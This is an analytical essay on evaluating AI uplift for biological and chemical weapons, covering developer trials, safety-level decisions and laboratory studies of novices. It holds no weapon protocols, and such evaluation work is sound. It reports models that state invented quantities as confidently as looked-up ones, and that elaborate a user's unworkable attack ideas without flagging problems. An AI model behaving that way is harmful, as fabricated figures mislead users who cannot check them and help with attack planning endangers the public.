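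Anthropic ran two trials for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In the first, biologists with doctorates wrote a protocol similar to the earlier one. The 12 who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, by Anthropic's count, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview users also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one still had two critical failures. The size of the gain over the internet alone is less clear than its direction, because summaries of the card differ on the internet-only group's score. They put the score with the model at about 0.64, but for the internet-only group *Section 2*, an online summary, gives 0.27 and another gives 0.37.

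Mythos Preview made about as many critical errors when it worked alone with software tools, averaging 4.0 over five attempts. Even people with doctorates in biology added little to what the model could write without them.

In the second trial, ten biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Outside graders did not judge any plan to be both greatly helped by the model and likely to succeed. They found that the model sometimes developed a user's unworkable idea at length without pointing out the problem. Specialists in the field, by contrast, consistently built largely feasible scenarios. The model helped people more when they already knew more, which is a good reason to worry more about trained users than about beginners.

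When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, five teams of three wrote attack plans, and every plan had critical gaps. A chemistry trial compared seven chemists who used the model with three who had only the internet. The model helped, and Anthropic described the overall gain as moderate, but an internet-only group of three is too small to estimate the size of that gain. Testers also found that the model stated invented quantities as confidently as ones it had looked up. Testers could tell the two apart only by recalculating them, which is much harder for a novice than for a chemist.

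The most impressive result came from a harmless exercise in which pairs of one biologist and one expert in using language models had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist beat all three pairs with a plant disease specialist, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The model may have done so, but with only six pairs, the top two would both be generalist pairs one time in five by chance. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better than the generalists.

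### From test results to safety levels

These results led developers to tighten their safety measures from 2025. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic first applied it to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out this danger. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) quotes the company as calling the decision "precautionary and provisional".

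OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run software. It treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model could do this and was acting as a precaution. Both companies introduced classifiers along with the stricter levels.

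A stricter level therefore means that the developer can no longer rule out, from its tests, that the model could guide a novice to a weapon. This is a sensible rule for deciding on safeguards, since waiting for proof would mean waiting for something close to an attack. But people who cite ASL-3 or "High" as evidence that chatbots already enable novices are overinterpreting these levels.

Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker, so a new model can count as dangerous even if it adds little to the models that people could already download. This comparison makes sense for tracking the total effect of AI, but it doesn't show how much risk one more release adds.

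Anthropic now uses two categories for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is close to the old ASL-3 and concerns known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could cause far greater harm than past catastrophes. In the Mythos 5.1 system card from September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it could not say with full confidence whether the model had reached CB-1, but would treat the model as if it had. It concluded that the model was below CB-2 because its new ideas were weak, its judgement was poor and it made mistakes that take expertise to catch.

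Anthropic's overall assessment has become a little more pessimistic. It called the remaining risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" for Mythos Preview and "low, but still not negligible" for Mythos 5.1. Between those two assessments, Anthropic downgraded its February verdict in its August risk report, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

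The definition of CB-2 also changed. For Mythos Preview, it meant giving "significant help" to capable groups. Anthropic admitted that many existing models already met this definition, read literally, and said it would probably rewrite the policy to match its intent. By September, a model had to be able to replace scarce world-class specialists to count as CB-2. The new definition is clearer but harder to meet, and the company that sells the model chose it.

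OpenAI's most prominent recent rating is for cybersecurity. The company announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was its first model to reach the "Critical" level, which is above "High". This rating is not evidence about biology.

### When the tests run out

A test stops being useful for tracking progress once every new model passes it. Anthropic treats the experts' VCT score of 22.1% as the level that deserves attention, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already passed it in 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 47.7% and Mythos Preview 57.4%. Anthropic's later models have scored about the same as Mythos Preview, including Mythos 5.1 at 58%.

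Small differences between these scores mean very little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. The highest achievable score may also be well below 100%. Justen found that models' scores had levelled off on several older biology benchmarks, and suspected that some of the answer keys contained errors.

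A good test score doesn't guarantee success in practice. Anthropic plans to drop a DNA design test from future system cards because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work. It also warned that there would be a large gap between writing even a perfect protocol in its virology trial and carrying it out.

Because models have saturated the automated tests, Anthropic relies more on experts who work with a model and rate its help from 0 to 4. These ratings can vary a lot. Two of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1 gave it a 3, meaning it was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside critique, agreed that the model was probably below CB-2 but objected that the decision depended on so few people, possibly fewer than ten.

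Its other complaint was that Anthropic had not reported any outside check of the chemical and biological results, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to assess for other dangers. Developers have commercial reasons to prefer a lower rating, and outsiders often can't repeat the tests because they only have access to the public model. When SecureBio tested an unreleased model in 2026, two of the public models it used for comparison refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some benchmarks, so it had to estimate their ability from the questions they did answer. The critique proposes giving an independent assessor the unpublished data and letting them publish their own conclusions, an approach SecureBio has already tried with one of Anthropic's risk reports.

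## The claim that 2024 models were already enough, December 2025

The worry behind the claim predates the tests. Brent, McKelvey and Matheny (2024) wrote in *The New Bioweapons*, a Foreign Affairs essay, that biological technology, "now boosted by artificial intelligence", had made it simpler than ever to produce diseases. Ten months later, Brent and McKelvey (2025) described conversations with Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the preprint *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*. They concluded that these models could accurately guide users through one test case in biology, contrary to recent claims that current models posed minimal risk.

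RAND published a revised version on 31 December 2025, in which Brent and McKelvey concluded that "models are already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". The revision used the same models and test case as the preprint but made a much larger claim, about a whole weapons project rather than one laboratory task.

### How the argument works

Brent and McKelvey say that existing safety assessments wrongly assume a weapons maker needs tacit knowledge, and that they use benchmarks that miss how AI can help both beginners and people who already have relevant skills. They propose looking instead at "elements of success", the things a technical project needs to work, such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures.

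The argument has three premises: language models can describe the elements of success in words, people without formal training have managed hard technical projects before, and three models released in 2024 gave accurate guidance on the test case. Brent and McKelvey conclude that a motivated user could already get enough guidance from existing models.

Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia wrote about the first premise in a 2026 blog post, *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*. The idea of tacit knowledge has roots in economics, where Friedrich von Hayek used it for the local understanding that buyers and sellers act on but often can't fully explain. Michael Polanyi applied it to science, which relies on know-how that researchers pass on through practice and tradition. Brent and McKelvey want to break this know-how into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could explain each one.

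That is a sensible way to make a vague barrier testable, but Turner notes that, on the paper's definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. So whatever a model can explain was never part of the barrier. The barrier is the knowledge that remains, and reading the model's answers can't show whether that knowledge is trivial or decisive. For example, nobody can learn to ride a bicycle from a written description, but most people learn quickly once they have a bicycle, while other skills that are just as hard to describe take years.

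### The bomb-maker who taught himself

The evidence for the second premise is mainly a historical case. Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the 2011 attacks, made explosives and built a bomb without formal scientific training, relying heavily on material from the internet. Turner reports that Brent and McKelvey spend a whole chapter on the case and assert that the work was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

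Breivik's case shows that untrained people can carry out demanding and dangerous technical projects. It is much weaker evidence about uplift from language models, because he didn't have one. If a determined person could learn enough from the internet in 2011, a model has less room to add anything.

It also doesn't show that written instructions were enough. Turner stresses in the summary that Breivik had to choose between alternatives, work around practical constraints and repeatedly fix unexpected problems, so he seems to have acquired tacit knowledge through trial and error.

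The comparison between chemistry and biology is also doubtful. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera points out that a trace of contamination is usually negligible in chemistry, while in biology an unwanted organism can multiply until it ruins the work. A biological procedure with fewer or simpler steps could therefore still tolerate less error than a chemical one. An explosive is also not a chemical weapon in the usual sense, so the case adds little to the separate evidence on chemical agents.

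A single success also doesn't show how many people tried and failed. Olvera cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed no one. A reader of the essay who had worked with DNA objected that this was "freakish incompetence" and might not happen again. That may be right, but Breivik's success might be just as unusual. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate for either trained or untrained attackers.

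### What the conversations can support

Only the third premise rests on tests of the models themselves. Brent and McKelvey held the conversations and judged the guidance accurate. This evidence supports some of the five statements set out at the start much better than others.

| Statement | What the conversations contribute |
|---|---|
| Response | Strong evidence: all three models gave guidance |
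| Accuracy | Support from expert judgement, on one test case |
| Completeness | Some support, because Brent and McKelvey used the elements of success as a framework |
| Usability | None: no novice tried to act on the guidance |
| Uplift | None: there was no internet-only group |

Independent evidence gives some reason to take the accuracy finding seriously. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored most of the virologists, although it got about two-thirds of the questions wrong. The questions were designed to be difficult, so its error rate on an ordinary procedure should be lower, but probably not low enough to assume that a long conversation contained no serious mistakes.

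Agreement among three models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because developers train their models on much of the same published material and the same two people chose the test case and assessed the replies. A mistake in their judgement could affect all three results. The finding would be considerably stronger if outside graders assessed the replies without knowing which model had produced each one or what conclusion the study was meant to test.

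Even judging whether laboratory instructions are good is difficult. McKelvey worked on this problem in another RAND study. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested software for grading models' instructions for common laboratory procedures. They found that a model could provide relevant instructions, but they needed a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy before drawing firm conclusions. They had trouble writing marking schemes that properly assessed clarity and the order of the steps. Both matter a lot to a beginner, who may not notice when two steps are in the wrong order.

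An expert's conversation can also make a model look more useful than a novice would find it. Experts know which details to ask for and can tell when an answer has gone wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed novices' conversations from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models of that time handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models do. The 2024 models were probably no better at this. A model could therefore pass Brent and McKelvey's test and still not help the novices they are worried about.

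The last gap is between the test case and a weapon. Brent and McKelvey say that the test case applies to producing other pathogens, and Turner reports that they regard the models' guidance as generalising beyond it. This is plausible because laboratories use many of the same methods for different organisms. But one test case can't show how far the guidance generalises, or whether the models would be as accurate on less well-documented work. Even someone who succeeded completely in the laboratory would still need the scale and means of delivery that an attack requires.

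The paper still offers expert-judged evidence that three public models could give accurate guidance. That is a good reason to reopen the question that Peppin and colleagues had answered reassuringly a year earlier, but not enough to reverse their answer.

### The case that hands-on skill is the obstacle

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, presents the strongest opposition to Brent and McKelvey's first premise. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people have made similar predictions about each new technology since the 1980s, and that the predictions mistake access to instructions for skill.

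The main evidence comes from the Soviet weapons programme. One institute designed anthrax and smallpox weapons and sent extensive written protocols and samples to the facilities that were supposed to produce them. The staff there could not make the weapons until the original designers came to help. It took five years to produce the anthrax weapon. Even with scientists from the institute working alongside the staff, adapting the protocol to local conditions required three more years of experiments.

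This is good evidence that documents alone can be insufficient, even for a state programme with its own facilities. The implications for a chatbot are less clear. The Soviet staff had a fixed set of documents, and what helped them was contact with people who could respond to their problems. A language model can also answer follow-up questions, and some of the visiting scientists' help may have been advice of this sort. The project was also industrial production, a much bigger job than a laboratory task. Ouagrham-Gormley's example is therefore a stronger objection to the claim about weapons than to the claim about the test case.

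In response to the point about follow-up questions, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that users without enough knowledge of the field can't judge whether a model's advice is correct, and that correct advice still doesn't give them the skill to carry it out or adapt it to their own conditions. Some personal skill is unconscious, so even experts may not know which of their actions make an experiment work. They can pass it on only by working side by side with someone for a long time. Other know-how is spread across a team, so no single member has all of it. A model trained on text would have trouble learning any of this, because nobody wrote it down.

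Olvera makes a similar argument about individuals. Instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, but biologists learn the physical work through something like an apprenticeship, with many failures. If learning the physical work is the hard part, getting instructions faster changes little. Olvera concludes that tests of what a model knows may measure the wrong thing.

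Developers have tried to test tacit knowledge, but only with written questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test made with Gryphon Scientific. Some questions are obscure to anyone who doesn't work in the field and know the right people, and others have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure. Every model OpenAI tested, including its two open-weight models, scored above 63%, the 80th percentile among experts with doctorates, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

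That result is impressive for knowledge that is hard to find, but a multiple-choice question can only test what someone has managed to write down as an answer. Ouagrham-Gormley objects to this narrow definition, which treats tacit knowledge as a collection of tips that experts could state if asked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the more careful claim that models can provide "some kinds" of tacit knowledge. Revill and Jefferson, who studied tacit knowledge in biological weapons programmes, likewise write that changes in science and technology, particularly information and communications technology, have partly eroded some aspects of it. This middle position fits the evidence better than the claim that tacit knowledge is no barrier or that words can't lower that barrier.

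### SecureBio's reply

In October 2026, Jia and colleagues, SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, argued that the debate groups together skills of very different difficulty. They accepted that some expertise takes years to acquire, and sorted the skills by how long a beginner would need to learn them.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
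| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills, so inexperience offers much less protection than people assume. As evidence that these skills are common, they cite an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, and the 7,500 students, some still at school, who compete each year in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biological systems.

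These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but not that they can learn it alone, since most students have teachers, equipped laboratories and classmates who have made the same mistakes. The learning times are also the scientists' estimates, not measurements. Still, needing several weeks instead of several days would not hinder an attacker much, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on inexperience as the main protection.

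In a passage from the essay quoted by Turner (2026) in *October 2026 links*, the SecureBio scientists say they do not claim that anyone who learns basic skills will immediately be well equipped to develop a weapon. They also left the question of how AI changes these barriers for a later essay. Their argument therefore weakens one objection to Brent and McKelvey but doesn't provide the missing evidence about the models.

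Together with the written tests, though, it suggests how the claim could be true. Models do surprisingly well at troubleshooting, which is among the slower skills in the table to learn, while the manual skills they can't convey well in text are among the fastest. A person could practise the manual work for a few weeks and rely on a model for the judgement that normally takes years to develop. The model would have to be reliable enough for a beginner to follow without being able to check its advice. The dispute over tacit knowledge would then be partly about accuracy, which is easier to measure.

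The available laboratory evidence gives some reason to doubt Brent and McKelvey's claim about 2024 models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with harmless tasks, found no significant difference in overall success between novices with models and novices with the internet alone. Some people blame the participants' lack of hands-on skill, in which case accurate text would not have been enough. Others blame bad advice from the models, but the models of 2024 would probably have given advice that was at least as bad. The trial could not rule out a moderate benefit, however.

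SecureBio's argument also shifts attention to people who already have basic training. There are a great many of them, they need less help, and they are better at spotting wrong answers. Brent and McKelvey made a related point when they criticised benchmarks for leaving out help to people who are already skilled. The claim about 2024 models is more plausible for a biology graduate than for a complete beginner, but their conversations don't test it for either.

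Laboratory robots may also make hands-on skill less important. The experts Olvera interviewed, including the most sceptical, expected that robots could eventually take over much of the work that now requires practice. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes an early system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that turns plain-language requests into DNA experiments. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its supplies and deal with some equipment failures, and the study did not show that novices could use it for dangerous work. But if such laboratories spread without checks on the requests they receive, an old model's instructions could become more useful.

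### What the authors recommend

Brent and McKelvey want benchmarks that test whether a model can guide someone through each of the elements of success. Developers could use the results in fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) to make future models safer before release. Such benchmarks would improve on tests of isolated facts, but even a very good one would measure accuracy and completeness rather than uplift.

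It would also do nothing about the models in the paper. The preprint conceded that it might already be too late to introduce better benchmarks in a useful way, and the RAND version says that broader interventions may still be needed to avoid catastrophe. According to Turner, these include controls on who can use the most powerful models and who can obtain sensitive enabling capabilities. Only controls outside the model can help once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

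Ouagrham-Gormley would start by strengthening export controls and adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, rather than by regulating AI. The two sides disagree about how much a chatbot contributes, but both see value in making the physical work harder, so policymakers can act on that before the dispute is settled.

Zhang and colleagues put the burden of proof on governments and developers, who should either show that deployed models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or add much stronger safeguards. This is a reasonable rule for new releases, but it doesn't settle what 2024 models can do.

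### What would confirm or refute the claim

The cheapest useful test would be an independent review of the existing conversations. Specialists could grade them in a secure setting, without seeing Brent and McKelvey's verdict, and mark every error that would stop the work. Adding conversations with planted errors would show how many mistakes the graders miss. If several specialists found no serious errors or gaps, the claims about accuracy and completeness would be much better supported. If they regularly found errors that a beginner could not have caught, the paper's main finding would be in doubt.

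Testing usability and uplift would require a controlled trial in which novices used a 2024 model for a harmless laboratory task. Including participants with basic biology training would show whether the models mainly help people who already know some biology. Llama 3.1 is the obvious choice because the result would still apply to the copies people have.

The researchers would also need to decide in advance what counts as "guiding" someone, including the user's level of skill, the time allowed and the rate of success required. Otherwise, no trial could count against the claim. Brent and McKelvey refer to motivated users, so if the participants failed, a defender of the claim could always reply that a real attacker would have tried harder or for longer. That reply has some merit, since Breivik was far more determined than most paid volunteers are likely to be.

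A large, clear gain over using the internet alone would confirm that a 2024 model helps with the kind of work in the test case. A narrow confidence interval around zero gain would be strong evidence that it doesn't, at least for people like the participants.

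## Trials in real laboratories, 2025 and 2026

Nobody has published a laboratory trial devoted to Llama 3.1, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the models that Brent and McKelvey used. The closest substitute is a trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. It gave novices harmless laboratory tasks and gave half of them access to the best models then on sale. If the 2024 models could already guide users through making chemical or biological agents, access to these newer models should have made a visible difference.

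### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial of 153 people recruited from the Boston area. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biology or a related science, so many already knew something about the subject.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models available at the start included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as they were released, in the last three weeks of the trial. Participants could switch between models or use several at once. The models ran without safety classifiers, so a classifier blocking harmless laboratory questions can't explain a poor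 result.

Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August. The internet-only group could read discussion forums but not post in them, and the researchers blocked messaging apps and email for both groups.

The five tasks were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) and a final measurement. Together they represented the skills someone would need to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers kept the tasks separate and chose low-risk materials so that nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous.

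Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. The laboratory was fully equipped, but participants had to choose what they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant materials. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main comparison in advance, which made it hard to pick a convenient result afterwards. They did lower the passing mark for virus production after the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group.

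### What the novices managed

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
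| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Final measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The P value for the main result was 0.759. The researchers had chosen a one-sided test, which can detect only whether the models helped. If the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the models would occur by chance about 76% of the time.

None of the differences on single tasks was statistically significant either, although growing cells came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at that task, compared with 63% of those without (P = 0.025). This result is weaker evidence than its P value suggests, because it leaves out people who dropped out after the random assignment and the researchers didn't correct for testing several tasks. But people with models also succeeded at growing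 cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, so the models probably did help with this task.

More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells without a mentor or a model, although the researchers had expected the task to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. This supports SecureBio's view that a beginner can learn some basic laboratory skills fairly quickly, at least in a laboratory that someone else has equipped.

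Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people with models rated it above any single model. They did use the models, asking an average of 23 questions a day. But between the second and eighth weeks, they became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without models became more convinced that they were missing out.

### Why so few successes settle so little

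Only nine people completed the core tasks, so one or two participants could change the result substantially. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18, suggesting a slight advantage for models, while two fewer would have lowered it to 0.39.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. The interval is wide even with 153 people recruited, because the precision of the ratio depends mainly on the number of successes.

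The researchers had expected many more participants to finish the core tasks. Their pilot work suggested that about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the model group would do so, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap of that size. With the success rate they actually saw, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

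The trial gives fairly good evidence against a very large effect but little evidence for or against a moderate one, so "LLMs didn't help novices" is too strong a summary.

### The 1.4-fold estimate

After seeing these results, the researchers fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. This let them use the results on each task to improve the estimates for the others, and account for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that on a typical task of this kind, people with language models would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without them, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that language models help at all at 85.5%.

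The same method gave a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate is above 1, although the raw ratio was 0.79, because most of the information comes from tasks on which many people succeeded, such as growing cells, and people with models did better on those. Relying on those tasks is reasonable if help with easier tasks is a good guide to help with harder ones. DNA assembly is a reason for doubt, since people with models did slightly worse on it.

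The researchers also did not plan this analysis in advance, which gave them more freedom to find a pattern. However, they got similar pooled estimates from several versions of the statistical model.

A ratio of 1.32 would raise the success rate on the core tasks from 6.6% to about 8.7%, or two extra successes for every 100 people. At the top of the interval, the rate would be about 15.5%, or nine extra successes. Whether either increase would be alarming depends on how many people are trying, which no laboratory trial can measure.

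The estimate is still much lower than the written tests suggested. Zhang and colleagues found that models more than tripled novices' accuracy on biology questions. The two measures differ, but a gain of that size in the laboratory would lie outside Active Site's interval.

### Getting further without finishing

Because a pass or fail result doesn't show how far people got, the researchers divided the four later tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The model group was ahead on 21 of them, all but the last step of DNA assembly.

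A lead in 21 out of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who completes the sixth step of a task has already completed the first five, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead throughout. The researchers' analysis of how far people progressed accounts for this. It puts the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, which is suggestive but well short of certain.

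Judging by the individual steps, the models seem to have helped people get started more than they helped them make the right choices. More of the people with models began the tasks, and they submitted their first requests for materials sooner. But by the trial's original count, they chose the right materials about as often as the other group did.

This could matter for a determined person with more than eight weeks, because starting sooner leaves more time for repeated attempts. The researchers also suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to succeed eventually. But the model group's lead on DNA assembly disappeared at the very end, which is a reason not to assume this.

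### Ten people at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran an earlier and much smaller trial, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days on a common procedure with harmless bacteria. Five used only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT with o1, which OpenAI first released in 2024. Of the public laboratory trials, this one used the model closest in release date to those in Brent and McKelvey's paper.

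| Result | Internet only | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Intended product confirmed by a laboratory test | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the first row about half the time. People tend to quote that row, but the gap in the other two is only one person. The researchers themselves said the pilot was too small for a significant result.

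They also helped people who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to word another question to the model. This made sense in a pilot meant to find out how to run such studies, because it let them observe every stage of the work. But it also means the success rates don't show what either group could have done without that help.

The observations are more useful than the scores. In preparatory sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which they found distracting. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1, with a mode that does longer research before answering, seemed to fix this error, but participants then complained that reading the long answers slowed their work.

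A model with extensive knowledge of biology can evidently still give wrong information about the machine the user is working with, and written tests rarely detect such errors.

### The British government's unpublished studies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported more worrying results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The report states that novices in AISI's internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (physical laboratory work) when they have a language model. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed.

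AISI has not published the number of participants, the tasks or the success rates, and its statement doesn't include results for people without a model. In Active Site's trial, novices succeeded at hard tasks both with and without a model. Without that comparison, AISI's finding is consistent with large uplift, small uplift or none.

The link between use and success is also hard to interpret. Motivated people may both ask more questions and work harder at the bench, so the extra questions may not have caused their success. Active Site looked for the same link in the cell-growing task and found no clear sign of it. Both organisations could be right, since they used different tasks and perhaps different models, but AISI would have to publish more before anyone could tell.

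AISI found that non-experts who used a model to write instructions for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set, compared with people using the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI first saw models write feasible instructions by themselves in late 2024, and some model-written instructions have since worked in a laboratory. That date gives some independent support to Brent and McKelvey on accuracy, but not on uplift, because AISI's studies of written instructions and Active Site's trial together suggest that a novice can have a much better plan and still not do much better in the laboratory.

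### What the forecasters expected

The result of the Active Site trial surprised most of the people who tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that collected forecasts from 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known.

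| Completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, even though they knew the work better than the others. They may have forgotten how hard it was to learn, or they may have pictured beginners with a supervisor. There were only 17 virologists, too few to put much weight on the ranking.

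There is another way to read their forecasts, though. The virologists expected novices to do well with or without a model, and their two medians imply a ratio of about 1.3. The superforecasters' medians imply a ratio of 2. So the virologists were furthest from the actual success rates but closest to the researchers' later estimate of how much models help. (Dividing one median by another is a rough method, and no individual need have predicted that ratio.)

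Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

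That small revision seems right, because the trial tested only one part of what an attacker would need and did not rule out a moderate effect. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of people without them did, their median rose to 0.7%. They evidently thought that the danger would rise with success in the laboratory, but much less than proportionally.

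The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the model group in a repeat of the trial was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts deserve some caution, because the forecasters had just learned that their earlier forecasts were too high, and forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast models improve on written tests.

### Where the model users went wrong

The trial did not establish whether novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill or because the models' advice was misleading. The distinction matters for older models because better text can fix only misleading advice.

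In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, published a more detailed analysis of the DNA assembly task. Before doing any physical work, participants had to choose the right materials from a collection and pick a suitable method. They could make both decisions using the information supplied, so a good model should have been able to help.

The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, although many of them had requested wrong sets of materials along with the right ones. Because only 12 of the 56 succeeded, lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that, in their last attempt, only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked.

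| Outcome of the DNA assembly task, model group | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used a combination or method that could not have worked | 31 |
| Used a workable combination and method but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Among people who had a real chance of succeeding, the success rate was therefore 12 of 29 (41%) instead of 12 of 56 (21%). Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that wrong advice from the models may explain part of the low uplift. The trial's researchers had already noticed that models often gave incorrect answers in this task, but the original count did not show how many people this could have affected.

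In the reanalysis, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so practical skill may still have mattered. The reanalysis also doesn't prove that a model caused each of the 31 bad choices, since people can misread or ignore good advice.

Better advice might have raised the number of successes in the model group from 12 to about 25. This rough estimate assumes that all 60 people who requested materials had made a workable choice and that 41% of them had then succeeded. The model group's success rate would then have been 32%, about 1.75 times the internet-only group's 18%. The estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% the upper limit on the success rate at the practical stage, and they note that nobody can know whether the others would have failed for some practical reason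 anyway.

One would also need the same count for the internet-only group to learn how much the models' errors hurt participants' results compared with using the internet alone. Members of that group had to make the same choices without a model's advice, and slightly more of them succeeded.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and they suggest that a new trial could find greater uplift. Their prediction is fair, but it is based on the quality of the advice, and 17 people in this one task failed despite having a workable plan.

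### What the results mean for older models

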